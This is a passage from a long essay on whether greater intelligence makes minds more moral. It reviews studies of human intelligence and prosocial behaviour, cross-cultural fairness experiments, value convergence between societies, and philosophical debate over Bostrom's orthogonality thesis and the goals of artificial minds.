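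There were more exceptions than he suggests. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark had both won the Nobel Prize in physics before they led a campaign against "Jewish physics". Oswald Teichmüller, whose mathematics is still important, organised a boycott of a Jewish professor's lectures in 1933. Many of the men who ran the Nazi regime were also intelligent. Eight of the 15 men at the Wannsee Conference, which coordinated the murder of Europe's Jews, had doctorates. When the American psychologist Gustave Gilbert tested the leading defendants at Nuremberg, their average IQ was 128.

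These cases show that highly intelligent people could be Nazis, but not how often they were. Aaronson could still be right that the very best scientists were less likely than others to support Hitler. But Germany had dismissed its Jewish academics in 1933, so many of the scientists who worked for the Allies had not chosen between the two sides on moral grounds. Their example shows that a tolerant country can benefit from the talent that an intolerant one drives out, but it does not show that talent makes people tolerant.

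### Farm animals and ethics professors

The growth of factory farming is harder for Pinker to explain, because it happened while test scores were rising, and in many of the same countries. According to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, people killed about 7 billion chickens for meat in 1961 and more than 70 billion a year by the early 2020s. The human population grew from about 3 billion to 8 billion over the same period, so the number of chickens killed per person more than tripled. Most chickens raised for meat now live in crowded sheds.

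*Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?*, an online essay, argues that people mostly know the ethical objections to how chickens are farmed but respond more to the cost of changing it. The essay gives a probability of at least 90 per cent that the most capable beings will cooperate with each other. It treats whether they will include weaker beings in that cooperation as a separate question, on which the human record with chickens is much less encouraging.

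Within a society, though, more intelligent people may be more likely to give up meat. In a study published online in 2006, Catharine Gale and her colleagues followed 8,170 people born in Britain in 1970. An extra 15 points of IQ at age ten was associated with 38 per cent higher odds of being vegetarian at 30, or 20 per cent after adjusting for sex, social class and education. But only 4.5 per cent of the sample called themselves vegetarian, and some of those ate fish or chicken. Global meat eating can rise despite this link, since rising incomes can increase it much faster than rising intelligence reduces it.

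Professional ethicists spend far more time than most people on moral arguments. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed more than 500 American professors and found that 60 per cent of ethicists thought it wrong to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 45 per cent of other philosophers and 19 per cent of professors in other fields. Yet 37 per cent of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their previous evening meal, compared with 38 per cent of all the professors. In a series of studies, Schwitzgebel and his collaborators found that ethicists were no more likely than their colleagues to vote, give to charity or answer students' emails. Historical records suggest that German ethicists in the 1930s were no less likely than their colleagues to join the Nazi party.

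In 2019 Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner published a survey of 417 professors in German-speaking countries with much the same results, except that the ethicists reported eating less meat. All these professors are presumably intelligent, so the comparison tests practice in moral reasoning, not intelligence. That still matters for Singer's escalator, because practised reasoners should be further up it. People might also choose ethics because they find it hard to be good, so studying it could improve them without making them better than other professors.

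An experiment reported by Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Singer in 2020 avoids that problem. They assigned 1,332 students to read about and discuss either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving, and obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 of them. Among students who had discussed meat, the share of purchases containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent, while the other group's share stayed at 52. Some students had also watched a video, so the arguments may not explain the whole drop, and the receipts covered only a short period. Still, this is some of the best evidence that moral argument can change what people do, and it gives no sign that the students had to become more intelligent first.

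### Swedish conscripts and their twins

The largest study of intelligence and generosity, Elinder and Erixson's *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior* (2025), used government records instead of self-reports. It covered 1.2 million Swedes, nearly all of them men born between 1951 and 1979. The men had taken tests of logical, verbal, spatial and technical ability at 18 or 19, before military service, and they had a reason to try because high scores led to more attractive postings.

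The economists then looked up three things the men did decades later. They checked tax records for at least one charitable gift of 200 kronor (about $20) between 2012 and 2015, electoral rolls for a vote in the 2009 European election, and the vehicle register for a household car that could run on a fuel such as ethanol or electricity. The table gives results from Elinder and Erixson's working paper, with each figure showing the increase associated with one standard deviation of cognitive ability, or about 15 IQ points.

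| Behaviour | All men | Within twin pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gave to charity | 41% (7.1 points) | 26% (4.7 points) |
| Voted | 30% (12.8 points) | 11% (4.8 points) |
| Had an eco-friendly car | 14% (1.7 points) | 13% |

The percentages are relative, so they look larger than the absolute changes. About 17 per cent of the men had given to charity, and the figure rose to about 24 per cent with an extra standard deviation of ability. Most men of above-average ability had no recorded gift. Men with the top score were more than five times as likely to give as men with the lowest. Among about 3,200 women who had volunteered for service, higher ability was also associated with more giving and voting, but the link with cars was weak enough to be due to chance.

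Intelligent men tend to have intelligent, well-off parents, who may have taught them to give. To allow for this, the economists compared 5,890 pairs of twin brothers and asked whether the brother with the higher score was more likely to give, vote or own such a car. Twins share parents, a home and usually a school, so differences between families cannot explain a link found within pairs. The estimates for giving and voting fell considerably, and the economists concluded that background factors explain almost half of the original link.

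The study did not separate identical twins from fraternal ones, who share only about half of the genes that vary between people, so some of the remaining link could come from genes that affect both traits. Yoon-Mi Hur concluded from a 2020 study of Nigerian twins that shared genetic influences entirely explained the link there. An illness or a good teacher could also have affected both one brother's test score and his later generosity.

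The published version has slightly different figures, and one result is weaker. Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* gives the overall increases as 40, 31 and 14 per cent. Petrova (2026), in *Intelligence found to predict prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving*, reports that the final analysis had 5,786 twin pairs and that the difference in car ownership between brothers, which had only just been statistically significant, no longer was. Education matters more in the final version, where it explains part of the link. Income does not help explain it, even though richer people can more easily afford to give.

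### What gifts, votes and cars measure

None of the three behaviours directly measures compassion, and the economists do not claim that any of them is mainly prosocial. A person may vote because they enjoy politics, or vote for a party that promises to keep foreigners out. Eco-friendly cars usually cost more, but the Swedish government paid private buyers a 10,000-kronor rebate on them between 2007 and 2009, so a well-informed driver might have bought one to save money.

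Charitable giving is the best of the three measures, but the records covered only 47 per cent of the money that went to approved charities. The rest came from bequests, organisations, and small or anonymous gifts. A donor appeared in the records only if he gave the charity his personal identity number, which could earn him a tax reduction. More intelligent men might have been better at claiming it. But donations did not cluster at 2,000 kronor, the smallest annual total that qualified, so the tax reduction probably wasn't the main reason for giving. The records also left out volunteering and help for neighbours, which less intelligent people may do just as much.

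Some good deeds take planning. In *Cognitive ability, health policy, and the dynamics of COVID-19 vaccination*, Elinder, Erixson and Öhman (2023) found that more intelligent Swedes got vaccinated sooner, but that the gap narrowed when people were given pre-booked appointments. Some of the apparent difference in public spirit was a difference in dealing with a complicated decision. The same could be true of finding a charity or voting in an obscure election.

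The link can also reverse for other kinds of generosity, such as support for redistribution. Mollerstrom and Seim (2014), in *Cognitive Ability and the Demand for Redistribution*, asked people how much income the state should redistribute, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Support was 5 points lower for each additional standard deviation of cognitive ability, about the same difference as for an extra $35,000 of average annual income. People with higher cognitive ability earned more and were more likely to think that success comes from effort rather than luck. They may sincerely believe that redistribution does harm, but that belief also serves their financial interest.

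In surveys of attitudes, by contrast, more intelligent people tend to describe themselves as more altruistic. Among 581 men who had taken the Swedish military tests, each extra standard deviation of ability went with 0.15 standard deviations more self-reported altruism. In a 2018 survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries, Armin Falk and his colleagues found a link of only 0.04, but they measured intelligence crudely, by asking people to rate their own skill at mathematics. *Mindfulness may be associated with less prosocial engagement among high intelligence individuals* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports a correlation of 0.29 between reasoning scores and self-reported helping in 759 Chinese students, so intelligence would account for about 8 per cent of the variation in helping. Among the students who scored highest on mindfulness, the link was negative, which nobody had predicted. More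 intelligent people may also be better at guessing which answers make a good impression.

### Games with money

Laboratory games can test generosity with real money. In the dictator game, one player receives a sum and decides how much to give a stranger, who has no say. Elinder and Erixson's review covers one-off games of this kind, as well as the prisoner's dilemma and contributions to a shared fund. It lists four studies in which more intelligent people were less generous or cooperative, three in which they gave more and two with no clear link. The samples were mostly small, so the disagreement could be partly chance, but the studies should agree better if intelligence had a large effect on generosity towards strangers.

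Intelligence matters much more when players meet repeatedly. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos grouped people by intelligence test score and had the members of each group play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with one another. The higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups cooperated about equally at first. Over time, cooperation became almost universal in the higher-scoring groups and declined in the others. Proto and colleagues had already reported this pattern in 2014.

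The more intelligent players probably did better because they foresaw what they would later lose by defecting. The effect was strong only in games where a quick gain leads to a larger loss, and the University of Bristol reports that less intelligent players in those games had trouble finding and following the best strategy. The researchers also grouped players by agreeableness, which they call "good heart" in VoxEU's *Why societies cooperate*. Agreeableness did less than intelligence to sustain cooperation in this game. More agreeable groups cooperated more at the start, but the difference did not last.

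Intelligence can also make people less cooperative towards those they consider less able. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players one another's intelligence test scores. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell because high scorers trusted low-scoring partners less. In another game, where both players gain by coordinating but prefer different outcomes, high scorers tried to force their preferred outcome.

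Other experiments change how much people think instead of comparing people of different ability. Researchers hurry volunteers, tire them, prime them to trust their intuition, or make them remember a long number while they decide how much to give away. If thinking made people kinder, these volunteers should give less than others. Economists who pooled 60 such experiments, with 12,574 participants in 12 countries, found almost no effect. Encouraging intuition changed giving by −0.015 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.070 to 0.041). Giving fell in 57 per cent of the experiments and rose in 43 per cent, but most of these changes could easily have been due to chance.

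So a little more deliberation makes people neither kinder nor more selfish on average. But the experiments change people's thinking for a few minutes at most, while Singer's escalator is supposed to work over years of argument.

### Effective altruists and organ donors

*Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared 65 people who had given organs to strangers with 119 effective altruists and 176 members of the public. Effective altruists belong to a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Those in the study reported giving away an average of 15.6 per cent of their income, compared with 10.5 per cent for the organ donors and 3.7 per cent for the public.

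The two groups of altruists had different strengths. The organ donors had more empathic concern and fewer psychopathic traits than the public. The effective altruists did not, and they were worse than the public at recognising emotions in written statements. But they did better on reasoning problems, including the cognitive reflection test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, the ball costs five cents, not ten. The organ donors did better than the public on another set of reasoning problems but worse on the cognitive reflection test, so very generous people need not be unusually good at overriding a first impression.

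Both groups were more willing than the public to help distant strangers and chose more effective charities when they had money to allocate. Within each group, Law's team found that reasoning and empathy each predicted impartial or effective giving on several measures when the other was held constant. In the public sample, empathy tended to be the stronger predictor. People with higher combined empathy scores were not significantly less generous or impartial on any measure. But effective altruists who did better on a separate test of recognising emotions were less generous in a task that let them keep some money or pass a larger sum to someone else, and members of the public who did better on it put less weight on helping people outside their own circle. Overall, the results still count against the view, common among effective altruists, that empathy mainly hinders impartial, effective giving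 by making us favour people close to us.

Reasoning ability was less consistently related to how much people gave. In some analyses, better reasoners among both the effective altruists and the public reported giving away a smaller share of their income. Law's team suggests that reasoning may do more to help people decide where to give than how much to give. The animal experiments similarly suggested that intelligence makes an animal better at helping without making it want to help.

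The study had few organ donors, the real-world giving was self-reported, and the team ran many analyses, so some results are probably due to chance. The most important weakness is that effective altruists join a movement that values both reasoning and impartial giving, so the better reasoners among them may simply have learned its principles more thoroughly. The design cannot show whether either ability makes anyone more generous.

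### Possible explanations

Perspective-taking could help explain the link between intelligence and helping, since clever people may find it easier to work out what others need. In Guo's study, a questionnaire measure of empathy accounted for about 29 per cent of that link. But the questionnaire combined perspective-taking with emotional concern, and all the measures came from a single survey, so helpful people might just have described themselves as empathic. The effective altruists gave a lot despite being poor at recognising emotions, and people with psychopathic traits can understand others without caring about them.

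Giving may also cost intelligent people less, because they earn more and can more easily replace what they give away. The Swedish finding about income counts against this as the main explanation. Foresight explains cooperation in repeated games well, but it cannot easily explain a small gift to a charity that will never repay the donor. Concern for reputation could explain the gift if donors tell their friends, but few people would learn of a gift recorded only by the tax office, and voting in a European election does little for anyone's reputation.

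The cultural explanation seems more promising. Intelligent people may learn their society's moral rules faster, a possibility Stewart-Williams mentions among several in *Smarter People Are More Prosocial*. Swedish schools and newspapers encourage people to vote, give and protect the environment, and education explained part of the link between intelligence and prosocial behavior there. If this explanation is right, intelligent people could also adopt cruel values faster in a cruel society, which would help to explain why men with doctorates took part in the Wannsee Conference. To test it, researchers would need to compare places with very different norms. Falk's survey found a positive link in many countries, but people approve of charity almost everywhere.

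Upbringing and genes explain a large part of the Swedish link, leaving less for other explanations. None of these studies changed people's intelligence and measured the effect on their generosity. Russell James's 2011 study came closest. It followed older Americans over time and found that they gave less to charity as their cognitive abilities declined. But they may have cared as much as ever and given less because they were ill, short of money, or no longer able to manage their accounts.

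### From humans to other minds

Even if further research showed that intelligence makes people somewhat kinder, it might do so only by informing motives they already had. Nearly all the people in these studies could feel some sympathy, had depended on adults for years, and had grown up among people who praised generosity. A clever person who reads about a famine can picture the victims and find a reliable charity, but the reading moves him because he already dislikes the thought of people starving. An equally intelligent octopus might lack that dislike and understand the report just as well without wanting to help.

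The other explanations may not apply to such a mind either. Foresight and concern for reputation give it little reason to be kind to those who, like chickens, cannot return a favour or tell others how they were treated. Learning a society's rules makes a mind kind only if the rules are kind and it wants to follow them.

One result from the altruist study suggests that much could depend on sympathy. Among members of the general public with high empathy, better reasoners attached more importance to doing the most good with a donation, while among those with low empathy they attached less. The analysis was exploratory and measured an attitude rather than kindness, so it needs repeating. Even the least empathetic people in the sample were far more like other humans than an octopus is, yet if the result holds up, differences in empathy among humans are enough to reverse the effect of better reasoning.

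## Whether human societies have come to share values: evidence from 2001 to 2026

Values should converge more easily among human societies than among very different kinds of minds, because humans share most of their mental architecture and their societies have traded, fought and exchanged ideas for centuries. If humans have not come to share values with one another, very different minds seem less likely to share ours. Experiments and written records suggest that people almost everywhere approve of some of the same kinds of conduct, but disagree about how much each kind matters and who deserves it. In surveys, national values diverged between 1981 and 2022.

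### Dividing money with a stranger

People usually play the ultimatum game for money, rather than for raisins as the chimpanzees did. One player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible. University students in many countries offer 40 to 45 per cent on average and refuse offers of 20 per cent about half the time.

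To find out whether this was human nature or only the behaviour of students, a team led by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich took the game to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Players were anonymous, played once, and divided a sum worth at least a day's wages. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reported in *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001) that people in none of these societies behaved as though they cared only about money, but that average offers varied far more than they had among students. The figures below come from their longer account, *‘Economic Man’ in Cross-cultural Perspective* (2005).

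| Society | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Lamalera, Indonesia | 57% | 4 of 20 (all invented by the researcher) |
| Aché, Paraguay | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Orma, Kenya | 44% | 2 of 56 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Quichua, Ecuador | 25% | 0 of 14 |

Players often seem to have treated the game like a familiar situation. The Au sometimes refused offers of more than half, probably because in their society accepting a large gift puts the recipient in the giver's debt. Aché hunters leave their kill at the edge of camp for others to find and share. Most Aché players offered 40 per cent or more, although nobody refused the low offers. Many Hadza hunters share meat only because they fear gossip and ostracism, and Hadza players made low offers and refused many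 of them.

To explain the differences, the team ranked the societies by how much people's livelihoods depended on cooperating with non-relatives, and by how much they took part in markets and larger communities. The fieldworkers lined up, compared the societies they had studied with their neighbours', and swapped places until nobody needed to move. Lamalera whale hunters, who go to sea in canoes with crews of a dozen or more, ranked highest for cooperation, while Machiguenga families, who mostly work alone, ranked near the bottom. A difference of one standard deviation on either ranking was associated with a difference of about half a standard deviation in average offers. Together the two rankings accounted for 47 per cent of the variation between societies, down from 68 per cent in the 2001 report.

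The rankings were subjective, and Henrich and colleagues could not tell whether markets made people fairer or fairer people traded more. Differences in how fieldworkers ran the game probably don't explain the results, because Henrich used the same procedure with the Machiguenga, the Mapuche of Chile and students in Los Angeles, and got average offers of 26, 34 and 48 per cent. But differences between societies accounted for only about 12 per cent of the variation in individual offers, and the rest was among people within the same society.

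*Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich et al., 2010) reports a second round of experiments, which used the ultimatum game and two similar games in 15 populations, ten of them new. The researchers measured market involvement more objectively than before, by the share of a household's calories that it bought instead of growing, hunting or fishing. Offers were about 2 to 3.4 points higher for each extra 20 percentage points of bought food, which implies a gap of 10 to 17 points between communities that bought all their food and those that bought none. Christians and Muslims also offered roughly 6 to 10 points more than other players, though this link was less consistent across the games.

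Low offers don't show that people are unkind. Henrich writes in Evonomics that the games test how people deal with strangers over cash, and that people who offer little are favouring their families and friends. In *Market exposure and human morality*, Enke found a similar pattern in the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups. Universalist values, which extend moral concern beyond one's own community, were more prominent among groups that used money and traded with other communities. If trade helps to produce fairness towards strangers, an intelligent species that never traded might not develop it, even if its members were kind to their friends.

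### Seven kinds of cooperation

The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry thinks that moral rules everywhere are solutions to problems of cooperation. He used game theory to predict that people in every society would regard seven kinds of behaviour as good: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property.

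Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested this prediction using more than 600 sources in which anthropologists had written about ethics in 60 societies. Coders searched each passage for any of the seven behaviours and recorded whether the people described thought it morally good or bad. Of the 962 judgements they found, 961 were that the behaviour was good. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people admired a man who stole openly. Vridar's *Universals of Morality (without God)* (2024) quotes Harvey Whitehouse's explanation that such theft took courage and asserted dominance, so bravery had outweighed respect for property.

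Most of the seven behaviours appeared in the records of most societies, but some societies' records lacked one or more of them. The coders had no judgement to count in those cases, so the near-perfect agreement covers only what anthropologists happened to write about.

Alfano, Cheong and Curry extended the work to 256 societies in *Moral universals* (2024). They compiled a dictionary of words related to each of the seven values and used a program to count how often those words appeared in the ethnographic texts. The results agreed reasonably well with the earlier coding by hand. Most of the values again appeared in most societies and in every region, with small differences by region and by how people got their food. Word counts are better evidence that a subject comes up than of what people think about it. The two studies also used the same archive of ethnographies, so any bias in what anthropologists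 chose to record would affect both.

Curry told the World Economic Forum (2019) that "everyone everywhere shares a common moral code". This goes further than his evidence, because the coders recorded only whether people approved of a behaviour, not how strongly. Suppose an official can give a job to his cousin or to a better-qualified stranger. Two societies may both approve of helping relatives and of dividing things fairly, yet people in one would call hiring the cousin corrupt, while people in the other would be ashamed of an official who refused him. The two societies would still be counted as agreeing on both values. ProSocial World's *Are large scale societies outliers when it comes to core elements* notes that the importance of different parts of morality may vary between cultures and between the political left and right.

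People can also agree that helping is good but disagree about who is owed help. An older survey, summarised in a supplement by Curry and colleagues, rated loyalty to the local community as at least moderate in 77 of 83 societies, but loyalty to the wider society in only 60 of 84. Nothing in the list of seven requires concern for outsiders. A war party that kills the men of a neighbouring village and takes their cattle could still be helping its group, showing courage, obeying its chief and dividing the spoils fairly.

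The studies are good evidence that humans facing similar social problems come to approve of similar solutions. This supports the evolutionary claim about convergence more than the claim about reasoning. The studies are much weaker evidence that people share concern for anyone who suffers.

### National values since 1981

Trade, education and mass media might have been bringing societies' values closer together, even if those values differed at the start. In 2024 Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev tested this idea with the World Values Survey, which has questioned people around the world since 1981. They looked at how 406,185 people in 76 countries answered 40 questions that appeared in all seven waves of the survey up to 2022. The questions covered subjects such as religion, the qualities children should learn, and whether divorce is ever justifiable.

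Because the questions used different scales, the researchers converted every answer to a number between 0 and 1:

(answer − lowest possible answer) / (highest possible answer − lowest possible answer)

They then averaged the answers in each country and calculated the standard deviation of those averages for each question and wave. This figure, which falls as countries come to agree, tended to rise, and countries moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions. As a check, the researchers also measured how far each country's average lay from the middle country's on every question, and this distance grew too.

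The spread between countries' views grew by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42 per cent on whether children should learn obedience. In Australia's first survey, 39 per cent of people named obedience as an important quality in a child, compared with 32 per cent in Pakistan's first survey. In the latest surveys, the figures were 18 per cent in Australia and 49 per cent in Pakistan. People in Europe, Oceania and the Americas generally became more tolerant of individual choices, while average views in Asia and Africa changed little. Neighbouring countries, however, became more alike.

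Countries can diverge in this sense even when they move in the same direction. Between about 2000 and 2020, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30. If Hong Kong is only moving more slowly, the gap could eventually close. The divergence has also slowed. Among 33 countries with data from all three decades, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but there was no clear change between the 2000s and the 2010s.

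The result also depends on which questions are asked. Countries moved apart most on questions about personal freedom and obedience. Answers about whether children should learn unselfishness were almost unrelated to this division, so people could disagree more about divorce without disagreeing more about unselfishness.

Similar differences have grown within China, according to Talhelm's *Why globalization might be pushing cultures farther apart*. His team built an index of collectivism from census figures on divorce, living alone and living with extended family. Rice farming required more cooperation than wheat farming, so Talhelm expected the rice-growing south to be more collectivist. The link between rice and collectivism was not statistically significant in 1990, but by 2020 it was stronger and significant, even though many people had left farming. He suggests that wealth gives people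 more freedom to live by values they already have. But the index measures how people live, which housing costs or migration could also affect.

Looking much further back, Galor, Klemp and Wainstock (2026) argue in *Cultural Evolution* that societies differ more in culture when their ancestors' environments differed more. If so, a people's values could depend partly on what its ancestors needed, even if all peoples inherit the same mental architecture.

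### Whether more reflection would help

People may disagree because they lack information or have not thought for long enough. Parfit expected almost everyone to agree under ideal conditions. The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse are more doubtful in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They ask whether, given good conditions for reflection, most people with power would reach the correct moral view and want to act on it.

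They think today's agreement is weak evidence about this. Nearly everyone values health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any purpose. With much better technology, people could pursue their final values more directly, and those values might differ greatly. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters might aim for undifferentiated bliss. Someone who thinks satisfying preferences matters might find that life nearly worthless, because a person in that state may have few preferences left. Some agreement also results from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

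MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who start at the same place will still be close together after each walks ten metres, but they may be far apart after 100 miles. In a note to *Convergence and Compromise*, they model two people's views as points that wander at random over a plane from a shared start. The expected distance between the points grows with the square root of time, so 100 times as much reflection would leave the two people ten times as far apart on average. But this model assumes that each person wanders independently. If good arguments pulled everyone towards the same view, the gap would stop growing. The two sides disagree about whether good arguments do this.

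Their main argument has two cases. If moral realism is true, people are more likely to reach the same beliefs, but the correct view may seem so strange that they don't want to act on it or even learn what it is. If realism is false, people who reflect from different starting points have to make many choices that no fact can settle. Two people might agree that only pleasure and pain matter but disagree about which experiences are best. They would also have to decide how much to trust their first impressions and how far they were willing to move from their present values.

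Advanced AI could help people correct factual and reasoning errors. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect many people to choose AI advisers that share their outlook, as politicians do with human advisers. People may also use technology to alter their own minds, and then humans would no longer share one mental architecture. A participant in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* argued that future humans would be so different from us that we should expect the future to be neither good nor bad on balance.

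Some readers objected that, after reflection, they would want other people, especially people similar to them, to get what those people want. People with different values might then support one another's aims. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that reflection could change both sides beyond recognition. They compare the hope for such mutual support to a six-year-old's confidence that she and a classmate will be best friends forever.

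A more serious problem is how much agreement MacAskill and Moorhouse require. They assume that only a narrow range of futures would be close to the best possible, so even small differences in values could lose most of what matters. Convergence on compassion would require much less agreement. Two people who disagree about which pleasures are best can both want to prevent torture. MacAskill and Moorhouse may be right that reflective people would not agree on an ideal future, but they could still all care about suffering.

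The same problem affects MacAskill and Moorhouse's most surprising conclusion. They think that, after reflection, agreement among humans but not aliens or AIs is less likely than either wide agreement among all three or almost none, though many people expect humans alone to agree. The preferences humans share are too vague to lead them to exactly the same view, and anything that could, such as a decisive argument, would probably persuade other minds too. But if rough agreement is enough, a shared dislike of pain and need for company might produce it among humans and have no effect on an intelligent octopus.

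### What "human-like values" could mean

Someone who predicts that intelligent minds will develop human-like values might mean the general rules that Curry's team found. Those rules allow so much that Darwin's intelligent bees could follow them, by helping their relatives, defending the hive bravely and sharing its honey fairly, and still think it a duty to kill their brothers.

The phrase might instead refer to more specific values, such as equal concern for strangers or tolerance of unusual ways of life, but many humans don't hold these. A mind with the values of a typical Canadian in 2020 would disagree with many people in Pakistan, and on some questions with many Canadians of 2000. A mind that learned its values from people would have to learn them from particular people, and their neighbours might think those values were wrong.

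Compassion for anyone who suffers, including strangers and animals, is one of these more specific values. Most people feel some of it, but they differ over how far it should extend and what they would give up for it. Humans have not yet agreed to give it great weight, even though their brains are nearly the same. Anyone who expects all intelligent minds to do so is therefore expecting more agreement than humans have reached.

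## The orthogonality thesis and its critics, 2008 to 2026

Artificial minds could differ from humans, and from each other, far more than people differ from one another. From 2008, writers on AI took up the dispute between Hume and Kant and asked what such minds would want if they became far cleverer than people. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that they could want almost anything, became the best-known answer. Some critics reply that a truly intelligent mind would reconsider a pointless or cruel goal. Others think that beliefs and values are too closely connected for a mind to transform its beliefs without changing its values.

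### The space of possible minds

In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, said that asking what artificial intelligences will be like is a trick question, because it treats them as a natural group. He compared the term "AI" to a word for everything that isn't a duck. He argued that humans form a natural group because they share a brain design, but two AIs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia.

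Yudkowsky argued that people should avoid saying that all minds do something, or that none do, because there are so many possible minds. Each bit in a description is either 0 or 1, so there are 2^1,000,000,000,000 different descriptions a trillion bits long. A claim that every mind of that size does something has roughly that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one such mind does it has as many chances to be true.

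The large number of possible minds does not show that any of them is both highly intelligent and cruel. There are infinitely many even numbers greater than 2, yet none is prime, because all of them are divisible by 2. Someone who thinks that great intelligence rules out cruelty can therefore accept that a vast number of minds are possible. That number also gives no reason to expect any particular mind to exist, since most possible minds will never be built.

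In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers asked what Hume's and Kant's views would imply about an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design cleverer machines, and so on. If Hume was right, the machines could have any values at all. If Kant was right that fully rational beings are fully moral, and if intelligence brings rationality with it, a "morality explosion" would follow. But intelligence might not bring Kant's kind of rationality, which may already include morality. Chalmers leaned towards Hume without being certain. He noted that Kant's view also had a drawback for the designers, because later machines might reject as irrational the values people had given them.

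### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, wrote that "intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He imagined a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals, meaning final values, on the other, where almost every point represents a mind that could exist. He qualified this with "more or less" and "in principle".

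"More or less" allows for a few exceptions, none of which rules out a highly intelligent mind that is indifferent to suffering. A very simple mind might not have enough memory for a very complicated goal. A mind has a goal only if the goal guides its decisions, and that may take some intelligence. And an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid, and could alter itself, would not stay intelligent for long.

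Bostrom's "in principle" claim is about what is logically possible. His examples were machines whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, calculate the digits of pi, or make as many paperclips as possible. He also thought such a machine would be easier to build than one with human values, but that is a separate claim about engineering.

Hume's theory of motivation would support the orthogonality thesis, because if beliefs alone cannot produce a desire, no amount of learning will. But many philosophers reject Hume's theory, and Bostrom described three ways the thesis could be true even if Hume's theory is false.

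1. Some beliefs might motivate by themselves, but a mind could also have a permanent desire strong enough to override them.
2. A mind might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate.
3. Engineers might build something so alien that it had nothing like beliefs and desires, yet still pursued a goal very effectively.

The first is the most convincing. A machine that counts sand could feel some pull towards kindness whenever it noticed suffering and still go on counting, much as people walk past beggars on their way to work. The second is harder to accept if people can discover moral truths, because a mind that was better than humans at every kind of enquiry would presumably discover them too. The third is hard to judge without an example.

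Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean only skill at finding means to ends. Parfit imagined a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. The man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at arranging for all his pain to fall on a Tuesday. Bostrom likewise held that even if every fully rational being would see what is right and do it, a mind could plan extremely well without being fully rational. This definition protects the thesis from most arguments in moral philosophy. The thesis would still be false if planning well turned out to depend on the same abilities as responding to moral reasons.

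Bostrom did expect some convergence among evolved minds. He thought it would not be very surprising if an intelligent alien cared about food, injury, predators and its offspring. If it came from a social species, it might also be loyal to its group, resent free-riders and worry about its reputation. Bostrom's list is close to what Darwin told Abbot about social animals, and it does not include kindness to outsiders. An artificial mind, by contrast, need not care about anything on the list for its own sake.

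### How to build a mind with any goal

Stuart Armstrong, who worked with Bostrom at Oxford, tried to show how minds with almost any goal could come about. He excluded goals that refer to the mind's own intelligence and goals so complicated that they would cripple the mind, such as one whose description took up five planets' worth of material.

He started with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, which would pursue any goal equally well but would need an impossible amount of computing power. He then imagined that such an agent existed and tried to design a smaller machine that would pursue the same goal and could run in our world. If it would succeed, the smaller machine is possible, even though AIXI is not.

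Armstrong argued that a mind about as intelligent as a human could be made to pursue almost any goal, because people already work this way under pressure. Someone threatened with a gun will work hard at almost anything, and people take jobs organising things they dislike. A programmer could build a similar threat into a single machine. One part, which need not be clever, would check whether the machine was getting closer to its goal, and the other would do the thinking and fear the first part.

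To cover minds more intelligent than humans, he imagined an Oracle, a machine that does nothing but answer questions accurately. A mind of ordinary intelligence could list its possible actions, ask the Oracle for the result of each, and choose the one that best served its goal. Darwin's intelligent bee could use an Oracle to find the most efficient way of killing drones, which would make it about as dangerous to them as a superintelligence that wanted them dead.

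A critic must argue either that nobody could build an Oracle or that using one would change the bee's goal. Using one might change her goal if she asked what she would want after a thousand years of reflection and took the answer seriously, but a bee that cared only about killing drones would have little reason to ask.

Armstrong added that if all superintelligent minds became kind, they would have to do so even when people tried to prevent it. Criminals who built a machine to help them, for example, would try to stop it developing scruples. Anyone who believes in universal convergence has to explain why they would always fail.

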